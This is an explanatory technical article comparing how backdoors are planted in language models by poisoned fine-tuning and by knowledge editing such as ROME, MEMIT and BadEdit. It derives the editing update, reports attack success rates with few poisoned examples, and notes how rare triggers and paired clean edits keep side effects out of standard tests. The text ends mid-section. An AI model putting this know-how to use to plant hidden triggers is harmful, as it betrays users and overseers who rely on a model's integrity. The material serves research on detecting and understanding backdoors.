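# Backdoors written by knowledge editing and backdoors learned by fine-tuning: how their mechanisms compare

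## Two ways to put a backdoor into a language model

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that makes the model produce a chosen behaviour when a trigger appears in its input, and leaves its other behaviour unchanged. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or a whole topic. The two main ways to install a backdoor are poisoned fine-tuning and knowledge editing. Poisoned fine-tuning continues the model's training on data in which some examples pair the trigger with the chosen behaviour. Knowledge editing calculates a small change to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and adds it directly, without ordinary training. Two models backdoored in these two ways can behave identically but may work differently inside, so a method that finds or removes one kind of backdoor could easily miss the other.

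### A harmless example

In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, to respond to a trigger, the meaningless rare word "tq". When the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, it answers "negative" for any review containing "tq", however positive the review is.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour, and by clean performance, how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. If a backdoor is meant to make the model answer "negative" and half the test reviews are negative anyway, a model without the backdoor will have an ASR of about 50%. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, therefore counted only reviews whose correct label was the opposite of the one the backdoor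 produces. On that measure, their model without a backdoor scored 4.2% because of ordinary mistakes, and a model with a simple fine-tuned backdoor scored 100%. Accuracy on clean reviews was 92.9% without the backdoor and 91.5% with it.

Measured clean performance also depends on the test used. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned on all 67,349 available reviews, ASR reached 99.37%, but the model's score on CoQA, a question-answering test unrelated to film reviews, fell by 29%. With only 15 reviews, ASR was 73.65% and the CoQA score still fell by about 25%. Testing only on film reviews would not have revealed these drops. This fine-tuning was the baseline their own method was meant to beat, so the results may overstate the damage that more careful fine-tuning does.

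### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Every layer adds something to that vector:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m$ is what its MLP adds. The vector that the layers add to is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from those scores. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds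 stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, so a signal that enters at layer 10 can have its effect at layer 30.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of what it copies from them. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs are summed. In a backdoor of the "tq" kind, the trigger is somewhere inside the review and the answer comes at the end, so at least one head has to move information about the trigger to a later position.

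The MLP layer processes each position separately. Leaving out small details, it computes

$$m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,x)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at that position, including what the same layer's attention has just added. The input matrix $W_{in}$ expands $x$ into a vector that is typically four times as long, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ suppresses many of its entries, and the output matrix $W_{out}$ maps the result back to the original size. Newer models such as Llama and Qwen have a more elaborate input side, with two matrices whose results multiply each other, but a single output matrix still comes last. (Readers who go to the papers should know that the usual names for the two matrices, $W_{fc}$ for input and $W_{proj}$ for output, change places in *BadEdit*.)

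In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed viewing the feed-forward layer as a memory. In this view, each row of the input matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching column of the output matrix is the value that the layer adds when the pattern occurs. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, and human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. For example, one key responded to text that ends in a time range.

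Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took a coarser view, and it is the one that matters for editing. For them the key $k$ is the whole vector that enters $W_{out}$, and the value $v$ is the whole vector that comes out, so $v = W_{out}k$. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones inside attention heads.) To see why a matrix can serve as a store, suppose that the keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$ all have length one and stand at right angles to each other. Then the matrix

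$$W = v_1k_1^T + v_2k_2^T + \dots$$

returns exactly $v_1$ for $k_1$ and exactly $v_2$ for $k_2$, and storing another pair takes one more term. Such a term, a column vector times a row vector, is a rank-one update. It adds a single output direction, scaled by how far the input points along a single input direction. Real keys overlap, so recall is only approximate and a new pair disturbs its neighbours a little; the editing formula of Meng and colleagues is built to keep that disturbance small.

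How literally to take the memory picture is debatable. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates hundreds of memories in each layer, and that in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of the individual memories' predictions. So a trained layer probably doesn't keep its associations in separate slots. But the algebra lets an edit add a new pair whether or not the old ones are stored separately.

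### What each route optimises

For poisoned fine-tuning, someone takes part of an ordinary training set, inserts the trigger into those inputs and replaces the correct answers with the backdoor response. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, write the training objective as a sum of two parts:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\mathcal{L}_c(f_\theta(x_c), y_c)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big[\mathcal{L}_p(f_\theta(x_p), y_p)\big] \Big)$$

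Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for its output on input $x$, and each loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the answer in the data. The poisoned term rewards the backdoor behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets how much that term counts. The clean term preserves ordinary performance and also makes the answer depend on the trigger. Without it, the film-review model could satisfy the poisoned examples by answering "negative" to everything.

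The formula doesn't specify which layer or component to change. In full fine-tuning, gradient descent can change all the model's weights to reduce the loss. LoRA, a very common variant that uses fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a low-rank addition to matrices the trainer selects.

In knowledge editing, the attacker first picks one or a few MLP layers to change. They then compute a key vector that represents the trigger and a value vector that leads to the response, and write the association into the layers' output matrices. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), developed by Meng and colleagues, changes a single matrix, while its successor MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. ROME does use optimisation to find the value vector, but it then calculates the weight change from that vector, whereas fine-tuning optimises the weights themselves.

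Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Position* that changing one fact takes thousands of examples with full fine-tuning, hundreds with LoRA and one with ROME, which modifies at most 1% of the weights. These are rough figures for facts. A backdoor is harder to edit in than a fact because the trigger has to work in many different contexts.

### From BadNets to BadEdit

Backdoor research on neural networks began with images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned the training data of a digit recogniser so that one bright pixel in the corner changed its answer. They also poisoned the training data of a road-sign detector so that it classified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. Inside the detector they found groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present, and they strengthened the backdoor by directly scaling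 up those neurons' input weights. Kurita and colleagues extended the idea to pretrained language models in 2020, with backdoors meant to survive a later user's fine-tuning. They too combined training with direct changes to the weights. Before training, they replaced the trigger word's embedding (the vector with which a token enters the model) with an average of embeddings from words that suggest the target label. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reported that standard fine-tuning changes only the top layers, which would give a backdoor in lower layers a better chance of lasting.

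Before knowledge editing was used for backdoors, Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to test their account of where GPT models store facts. A year later, Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT* used ROME to make the open model GPT-J-6B name the wrong person as the first on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1%. ToxiGen tests for toxic language, so it was unlikely to detect a false fact about space flight, but general benchmarks are also poor at detecting narrow edits. *PoisonGPT* is a borderline case of a backdoor because its trigger is the subject of the question. *BadEdit* (2024) used editing to create a full backdoor, tying an arbitrary trigger to a response across varied contexts in models from GPT2-XL to Llama-2-13B. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that weight-editing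 attacks that succeed on earlier models have less effect on modern open ones, so the method may no longer work as well.

### Three jobs for any backdoor

Gu and colleagues drew an idealised backdoor as two networks side by side. One does the ordinary task, the other detects the trigger, and a merging layer substitutes the attacker's answer when the detector is active. A real backdoor has to do all this within the model's existing architecture. The drawing suggests three steps that a backdoor in a language model must also perform: recognise the trigger, link it to a response, and carry the response out.

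In the film-review model, recognition means that something in the residual stream differs when "tq" is present. This is very easy for a rare word, because its token has its own embedding. A topic is harder, because the model needs a feature that responds to many different wordings. The link is whatever makes the presence of "tq" raise the score of "negative". Carrying out the response means giving "negative" the highest score at the last position, which a model that labels reviews can already do.

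So it seems that only the link has to be new, because there is no reason for an ordinary model to connect "tq" with a verdict on a film. This is a guess from the logic of the task. Fine-tuning could just as well build a new trigger detector or a new path to the output, and an edit might rely on existing parts that fine-tuning bypasses.

### Tools for looking inside

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, sort the techniques for studying such questions into those that observe a model's internal state and those that intervene on it. Observation can show what information the state contains, but an intervention is needed to show whether the model uses it.

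A probe is an observational tool, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. A researcher can run the film-review model on reviews with and without "tq", record the residual stream at some layer, and train a probe to tell the two sets apart. If the probe succeeds on new reviews, that layer contains information about whether the trigger is present. But text with "tq" produces different vectors from text without it in any model, backdoored or not, so a successful probe is weak evidence about the backdoor until someone trains the same probe on the original model for comparison.

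The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. This produces a ranking of tokens, roughly the answer the model would give if it stopped there, and can show the layer at which "negative" overtakes "positive". Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite the top token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. The lens could well miss a trigger signal in the middle layers.

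Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. If ASR falls, the backdoor depended on that component. If ASR doesn't fall, the backdoor may still have depended on it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that when a researcher ablates one attention head, backup components can make up for part of the lost effect (about 70% in one study they cite), so the ablated head looks less important than it was.

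Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. For a backdoor, a natural pair of runs is the same review with the trigger and with a neutral word in its place. Copying a vector from the triggered run into the clean run tests whether that vector is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Copying from the clean run into the triggered run tests whether the vector it replaces was necessary. The two tests can give different results if the behaviour needs two signals together. Inserting either one alone into the clean run does nothing, so both look irrelevant, yet removing either one from the triggered run stops the behaviour.

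Patching one component at a time also shows little or no trace of some interactions between two components; the researcher has to patch both at once to see them clearly. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) worked this out mathematically in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the interaction they predicted was more than ten times as visible under joint patching. It isn't clear how often missing such an interaction would change a conclusion. In the one published circuit where they tested this directly, changing an upstream head altered a downstream head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

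### Where the weights change and where the work happens

The location of the change is the set of weights that differ between the original and the backdoored model, which anyone with both copies can find by subtraction. The location of the computation is the set of components, changed or not, that the backdoor needs to work. Finding these components requires ablation or patching.

Ordinary factual recall shows why the two can differ. Meng and colleagues ran GPT2-XL on 1,000 factual statements, corrupted the subject's name with random noise, and then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. (Heimersheim and Nanda note that the results of this method, an early form of patching, are very sensitive to the amount of noise.) At the last token of the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers raised the probability of the right answer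 by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. Meng and colleagues interpreted this to mean that middle MLP layers recall the fact and attention in higher layers copies it to the position where the answer appears.

If a backdoor edit works the same way, the location of the change is one matrix, but the location of the computation includes attention heads many layers later that the editor never altered. Ablating those heads should stop the behaviour even with the edit still in place. Full fine-tuning can produce the opposite mismatch, because it may shift nearly every weight a little, and most of those shifts may be unrelated to the trigger. With LoRA, the trainer partly decides the location of the change, since only the selected matrices can change. Someone who compares weights and finds such a backdoor "in the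 attention layers" may have found only where the trainer put the adapter.

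## How an edit ties a trigger to a response

To install the film-review backdoor by editing, an attacker must change an MLP layer's output matrix $W$ so that it maps the trigger's key $k_*$ to a value $v_*$ that leads the model to output "negative". Many changes would do this, but most would also alter what $W$ returns for other keys. ROME selects the change that alters those other outputs least.

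### Deriving the update

Let the columns of a matrix $K$ be the keys that ordinary text produces at this layer. An edit adds some matrix $\Delta$ to $W$, which moves the output for any key $k$ by $\Delta k$. Over all the columns of $K$, the squared disturbance adds up to $\|\Delta K\|^2$. The new pair requires $(W+\Delta)k_* = v_*$, which is the same as $\Delta k_* = r$, where $r = v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one the matrix returns now. (Papers call this gap the residual. It has nothing to do with the residual stream.) The problem is then

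$$\min_\Delta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta K\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \Delta k_* = r.$$

The usual way to handle such a constraint is to attach a vector of multipliers $\Lambda$ to it and look for the point where the derivative of the whole expression is zero:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta K\|^2 - \Lambda^T(\Delta k_* - r), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = \Delta KK^T - \Lambda k_*^T = 0.$$

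Write $C$ for $KK^T$. It is symmetric, and if it also has an inverse, then $\Delta = \Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^T$. Putting this back into the constraint fixes $\Lambda$, and the edited matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk_*}.$$

This is a rank-one update, with $\Lambda$ as its output direction and $C^{-1}k_*$ as its input direction.

Meng and colleagues instead minimise the error on the stored values, $\|\hat WK - V\|$, and assume that the original $W$ is already the best least-squares fit to the stored pairs. Under that assumption, the two versions have the same solution. The assumption is doubtful for a real layer, which wasn't trained by least squares, but the derivation above requires only that we try to preserve the layer's current outputs.

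### Where C, the key and the value come from

$C$ measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in key space. Nobody can list the keys that a model stored during training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the vectors that enter $W$ while the model processes a sample of Wikipedia. The estimate can be rough. In *Concept-ROT*, Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2024) used 100 to 1,000 times less text and saw essentially no effect on their edits. The overall scale of $C$ doesn't matter for ROME either, because any constant factor cancels between $\Lambda$ and $C^{-1}k_*$.

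To compute the key for an edit to a fact about the Space Needle, Meng and colleagues run the model on texts that end in "Space Needle" and record the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the name. That vector depends somewhat on the preceding words, so they average it over 50 short random openings. Averaging mostly cancels the effect of the openings and keeps the name's contribution.

Meng and colleagues find the value by optimisation. They replace the layer's output at that same token with a free vector $z$, keep every weight fixed, and adjust $z$ by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer, such as "Paris", to a prompt about where the Space Needle is. A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as the same kind of thing. The final $z$ is $v_*$.

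The existing later layers turn $v_*$ into "Paris", so the procedure doesn't require $v_*$ to mean "Paris" on its own. The edit links the key to the response, and the unedited later layers produce the response.

This works well for single facts. When 7,500 false facts were written into GPT2-XL one at a time, the new answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of direct prompts and 96.4% of rephrased ones. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

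### A worked example

In a small example, a layer's keys and values have two entries each, and $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Ordinary text produces the key $(1,0)$ once and the key $(0,1)$ four times, so $C = \mathrm{diag}(1,4)$. The edit should make the key $k_* = (1,1)$ return $v_* = (1,3)$.

At present $W$ returns $(1,1)$, so the gap is $(0,2)$. Multiplying $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$ gives $(1, 0.25)$, and the product of that vector with $k_*$ is $1.25$. Hence $\Lambda = (0,2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6)$, and the update is

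$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.25\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\1.6 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\1.6 & 1.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited matrix returns $(1, 1.6+1.4) = (1,3)$ for $k_*$, as required. It also shifts the second entry of the output by 1.6 for the rare key $(1,0)$ and by 0.4 for the common key $(0,1)$. Although $k_*$ contains the two directions equally, the update weights the rare one four times as heavily.

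Replacing $C$ with the identity gives the update $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$. This update also meets the constraint, but it shifts the output for each key by 1. With the common key counted four times, the total squared disturbance is $1 + 4\times1 = 5$, compared with $1.6^2 + 4\times0.4^2 = 3.2$ for ROME.

The method therefore protects the model's behavior on common text by allowing more change on rare text. This suits a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the edit can use directions that are barely active in ordinary text. Most of the unintended damage may also occur on unusual inputs, which standard tests are less likely to include.

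### The edit as a graded detector

The example generalises to any key. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, show that a ROME edit shifts the output for a key $k$ by

$$\Delta k = p(k_*,k)\,r, \qquad p(k_*,k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk}{(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk_*}.$$

The number $p$ is a match score. It is 1 for $k_*$, and in the example it is 0.8 for $(1,0)$ and 0.2 for $(0,1)$. Multiplying these last two scores by the gap of 2 gives the shifts of 1.6 and 0.4. Scaling an input scales its score by the same factor, so $(2,2)$ receives twice the intended shift and $(-1,-1)$ receives the intended shift in the opposite direction. A key such as $(1,-4)$ has a score of zero, so the edit doesn't change its output.

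The edit changes the matrix's output for every input, in proportion to the input's component along $C^{-1}k_*$. It involves no threshold or exact-match lookup. If the backdoor as a whole seems to be either on or off, that abrupt change must come from the nonlinear parts of the model around the matrix, or from the final step where one token outscores the others.

An experiment by Grimes and colleagues shows both the grading and the switch. They used the ROME formula with a key that stands for a topic, such as computer science, and scored how well each prompt matched it. Prompts that scored near or above the average for the topic generally set off the behaviour. Missed triggers and false triggers both clustered where on-topic and off-topic prompts had similar scores. They then stored the same value under keys 2.7 and 4 times as long, so that a prompt with the original key received only a fraction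 of the value. As the key got longer, fewer prompts set off the behaviour, and those that still did had the highest scores.

A real edit is more selective when other keys overlap less with $k_*$. Hu and colleagues calculated $p$ between the keys of different facts in GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 models, and found some overlap in every layer of every model. Most scores were very close to zero, but a few were much higher. Scores were closer to zero in larger models. For a backdoor, this probably means that nearly all clean text gets almost none of the signal, but a few clean inputs get a lot.

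Overlap can also be too small for the edit's purpose, because the detector responds to similar vectors and two inputs with the same meaning can have quite different ones. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, calculated the same score between the key of a fact in English and the key of that fact in another language. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the score peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu at every layer. An edit keyed to the English wording would therefore deliver less than a tenth of its signal for the Hindi wording.

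### Many pairs and several layers

ROME inserts one pair at a time. In principle an editor could repeat it, but each new edit shifts all the earlier ones by their match score times the new gap, and these shifts pile up. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert many pairs at once. With the new keys in the columns of $K_1$ and their gaps in the columns of $R$, MEMIT minimises the total squared error on old and new pairs together, and the solution is

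$$\Delta = RK_1^T(C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}.$$

The new pairs are now further terms in the sum rather than a hard constraint, so the solution trades off fitting them against fitting the old pairs. For the single pair in the worked example, the formula gives the update $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.89&0.22\end{pmatrix}$. The entries for the two directions keep their four-to-one ratio, but the output for $k_*$ is $(1, 2.11)$ instead of $(1,3)$. The scale of $C$ now matters because it determines how much the old pairs count, and MEMIT includes a constant for adjusting it.

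MEMIT also spreads the weight change over several neighbouring layers, because earlier research had found that models are more robust when weight changes are small. It first looks for a vector that produces the desired answer when added to the residual stream at the highest of these layers. With three layers, the update to the lowest is meant to supply a third of that vector. MEMIT then runs the changed model again, measures how much of the vector is still missing at the highest layer, and has the middle layer supply half of the remainder and the highest layer the rest. The model must be rerun because changing a low layer alters the keys in the layers above.

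When Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 false facts into GPT-J at once, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 98.9% of cases. The figure was 50.2% when they applied ROME 10,000 times in a row. ROME did well up to about 10 edits but was deteriorating by 32. For very small numbers of edits, ROME's edits held up better under rephrasing than MEMIT's, probably because ROME enforces the new pair exactly.

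### Why a trigger is harder to edit in than a fact

When someone edits a fact, the subject's name largely determines the key. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that two facts about the same subject had nearly identical keys in GPT-J, so inserting the second fact with MEMIT often undid the first. This similarity makes it harder to edit several facts about one subject, but it also means that one averaged key is enough to recognise the subject in most sentences.

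A trigger such as "tq" can appear anywhere in any review. By the time its vector reaches a middle layer, attention has mixed in information from the words before it, and "tq" has little meaning of its own to keep the vector stable. Li and colleagues argue that the trigger's representation varies so much with context that no single key can represent it. With a single key, the edit would be weaker wherever the match score is low. If the stored key is $(1,1)$, as in the worked example, and the trigger produces $(0.5, 0.5)$ in another review, the edit delivers half its signal there. If the trigger produces $(0.5,-1)$, the edit delivers 20%.

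The response also has to be robust to competing text in the prompt. A fact edit changes the answer to a question about the subject, whereas the film-review backdoor has to produce "negative" after a whole review that supports "positive". Competing text can make even fact edits fail. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, inserted 1,000 facts into Llama-3-8B with MEMIT and counted an edit as successful only if the model's reply contained the new answer and not the old one. The success rate was 90.9% when the prompt stood alone, 72.7% after a sentence containing a word related to the old answer, and 46.4% after a sentence containing the old answer itself.

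Random sentences did much less harm in a related test, so extra text alone can't be the main problem for facts. Park and colleagues found that the related words drew an unusual amount of attention while the model produced its answer. Context therefore seems able to weaken an edit in two ways. It can shift the key so that the edited matrix responds less, or it can leave the key unchanged and supply competing evidence that later layers use. Both effects are likely to be worse for a trigger than for a fact.

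### How BadEdit deals with context

*BadEdit* builds on MEMIT and adapts it in three respects. Instead of one averaged key for the trigger, Li and colleagues take a separate key-value pair from every poisoned example. The key is the vector at the trigger's position in that particular text, averaged over some added openings, and the value is the vector at that position which makes the chosen response most likely there. The backdoor part of the update, with $A = C + K_bK_b^T$, is then

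$$\Delta_b = \sum_j r_j\,(A^{-1}k_j)^T,$$

where $k_j$ is the trigger's key in example $j$ and $r_j$ is the matching gap. This is a sum of rank-one terms over many keys, so it isn't strictly a rank-one update, even though people often describe editing backdoors that way. Its rank can be as high as the number of examples. How close it comes to rank one in practice depends on how similar the keys and gaps are.

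The sum also explains why an edit made from a handful of examples can work on new reviews. A new review produces a trigger key that matches each stored key to some degree, and the layer adds a mixture of the gaps weighted by those matches. If all the gaps push towards "negative", the mixture does too, even when no stored key matches closely.

The second adaptation is a paired edit that protects clean behaviour. Each poisoned example is paired with the same text without the trigger and with its correct answer. Li and colleagues derive keys and values from these clean texts in much the same way, solve for a second update $\Delta_c$, and add it to $\Delta_b$. Like the clean examples in poisoned fine-tuning, $\Delta_c$ counteracts a general drift towards the target answer. But the two updates are solved for separately rather than together, so $\Delta_c$ doesn't account for $\Delta_b$, which still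 shifts the output for any clean key that overlaps with a trigger key.

Li and colleagues also divide the examples into batches and apply them one after another. They argue that using all the examples at once brings too much noise and conflicting information into a single calculation. The editor recalculates keys and values on the already edited model, so each later batch has to supply only what earlier batches left missing. In their tests on GPT2-XL, five batches gave ASRs close to 100%, while a single batch gave lower ones. The procedure is a little like training in that it takes a few large calculated steps, each starting from the result of the previous one.

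### What 15 examples achieved

Li and colleagues tested four tasks, with 15 poisoned examples for each. In the table, the prompts contain no solved examples of the task.

| Task | Response when the trigger is present | ASR, GPT2-XL | ASR, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | "Negative" | 100% | 100% |
| News topics | "Sports" | 99.95% | 100% |
| A person's mother tongue | "Hungarian" | 99.84% | 99.97% |
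| Opinions on a subject | A dislike of the subject | 96.40% | 96.92% |

The unedited models gave these responses to triggered prompts at most 7% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 15 examples was erratic, with ASRs ranging from 0% for news topics on GPT-J to 98% for opinions on GPT2-XL. With the full training data, fine-tuning did about as well as the edit on film reviews and news. Li and colleagues also report that the edited backdoor had small side effects and survived later clean training well.

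The backdoor worked on film reviews even when the models could label them well. Without solved examples in the prompt, the unedited GPT2-XL labelled only 57.8% of clean reviews correctly, so the backdoor had little competence to override. With a few solved examples, accuracy rose to 86.1% on GPT2-XL and 92.7% on GPT-J, and the ASR was still 100% on both.

Other tests show more clearly what the edit stored. When the prompt asked for the sentiment in different words, the ASR on film reviews fell only to about 93% on GPT2-XL. When Li and colleagues kept the prompt but replaced the label "Negative" with "Bad", the ASR fell to 61% on GPT2-XL and 58% on GPT-J. The stored values apparently lead partly to a negative judgement and partly to the particular word the editor optimised them to produce.

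The choice of trigger also mattered. With only two batches, a meaningless rare string as the trigger gave an ASR of 100% on film reviews, while "love" gave 5.7% and "beautiful" gave 0%. With five batches, the common words reached 87% and 92%. Li and colleagues suspect that common words are hard to link to one response because the model has learned to use them in many ways. The formula suggests a similar explanation: a common word's key lies along directions that are frequent in ordinary text, and $C$ penalizes changes along those directions.

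### Evidence from newer models

GPT2-XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021) are small by 2026 standards. Li and colleagues also edited Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, with ASRs between 91.6% and 100%. The ASR rose more slowly on Llama-2-13B as they added examples, and they conclude that larger models need more data.

Grimes and colleagues later extended the method, using single rank-one edits without a paired clean edit to install backdoors in Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. *MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from fixed labels to free text, with an edit that makes the triggered model include preset content while it carries out the user's task. This edit also needed only a few examples and changed a small set of weights.

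Results for fact editing on newer models are mixed. In English tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Verma and colleagues found that MEMIT made the new answer more probable than the old one in only 27% of cases on one dataset and 5% on another. AlphaEdit, a later variant that confines the update to directions that stored keys barely use, succeeded in 76% and 97% of cases. Park and colleagues used a stricter test on the closely related Llama-3-8B, and MEMIT succeeded in 90.9% of cases. Verma and colleagues edited layers 16 to 20, while MEMIT usually targets earlier ones, so the difference may come more from the set-up than from the model.

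*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that 1,000 successive AlphaEdit edits to Qwen2.5-7B reduced the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to the level of guessing. A backdoor needs far fewer edits, so this failure is unlikely to affect it. The near-perfect ASRs on GPT2-XL and GPT-J are good evidence that an edit can tie an arbitrary word to a response, but much weaker evidence about how reliably the same procedure works on a current model, particularly one with far more than 13 billion parameters.

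## How the edited signal reaches the output

In the film-review backdoor, the edited layer writes its signal at the position of "tq", and attention heads have to carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its verdict. These heads must be in later layers, because the edited layer's own attention doesn't receive what its MLP adds. Most of the evidence about this step comes from edited facts, where the last token of the subject's name plays the role of "tq".

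### What a head can deliver

Leaving out normalisation, an attention head adds the following to the residual stream at the last position:

$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j\, U x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the matrix $U$ determines what the head copies, and the weights $\alpha_j$ sum to one. If an edit adds a vector $\delta$ at the trigger's position $t$ and the weights stay the same, the head's output changes by $\alpha_t U\delta$. The edit can also change the weights, because the head calculates each one by comparing a vector from the last position with a vector from position $j$, and $\delta$ alters the vector from position $t$. If $\alpha_t$ rises, the head copies more of the edited signal and less from the other positions.

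Suppose an attention head would add 10 to the score of "negative" if all its weight were on "tq", and 2 to the score of "positive" if all its weight were on the rest of the review. With a weight of 0.1 on "tq" and 0.9 on the rest, it adds 1 to "negative" and 1.8 to "positive", so it favors "positive". With a weight of 0.5 on each, it adds 5 to "negative" and 1 to "positive", so it favors "negative". The evidence in the review is still there, but less of it reaches the last position.

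Over-attention occurs when attention heads place an unusually large weight on the edited position. Edits may depend on over-attention, or the heads may carry the signal to the output well enough at their usual weights.

### One mask for thousands of edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that edits depend on over-attention. They used ROME and MEMIT to edit facts in GPT2-XL, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, then used a binary mask to look for weights that all the edits rely on. The mask has a one or a zero for each weight in the edited matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the mask, entry by entry, keeps the weights marked one and sets the others to zero.

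For ROME, they trained a single mask across 3,000 edits, each with its own edited matrix. If $o$ is the original answer, $o^*$ the new one and $s$ the share of weights pruned, the training minimises

$$\beta\, D_{KL} + \max(0,\, s - 0.1) + \max\big(0,\; 3 - [\log P(o) - \log P(o^*)]\big).$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far the pruned model's predictions are from those of the unedited model. The second term penalises pruning more than 10% of the matrix, and the third term applies until the original answer is about 20 times as probable as the new one. Because the loss directly rewards the original answers, the most informative results are those on edits not used to train the mask.

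| Method | Model | Weights pruned | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Unseen edits with the unedited model's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
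| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the original answer is again more probable than the new one. Before pruning, the original answer was more probable for at most 7.2% of edits. For MEMIT, the mask covers only one of the edited layers, so it removes an even smaller share of all edited weights (0.9% on GPT2-XL). The unseen edits concern the same ten kinds of fact as the training edits. On ten other kinds, the ROME mask reversed 77% of edits on GPT2-XL and 59% on Llama.

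The unseen ROME edits had replaced 204 different original answers. One fixed mask can't supply them all, so they must come from the remaining weights, which means the edits had left the old facts retrievable. In another test, Holmov and colleagues pruned whole columns of the edited matrix and had to remove 90–100% of it to reverse 90% of edits. This is a crude way to undo an edit, but it suggests that the model can rank the old answer above the new one with almost none of the edited matrix left.

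They also kept the mask active while ROME made new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which they take as proof that edits need the masked weights.

### The signal layer by layer

The residual stream is a sum, so researchers can apply the unembedding matrix to each term separately. This decomposition measures how much each attention and MLP layer adds to a particular token's score. Holmov and colleagues compared the contributions to the old answer in the original model with those to the new answer in the edited model, averaged over 1,000 facts.

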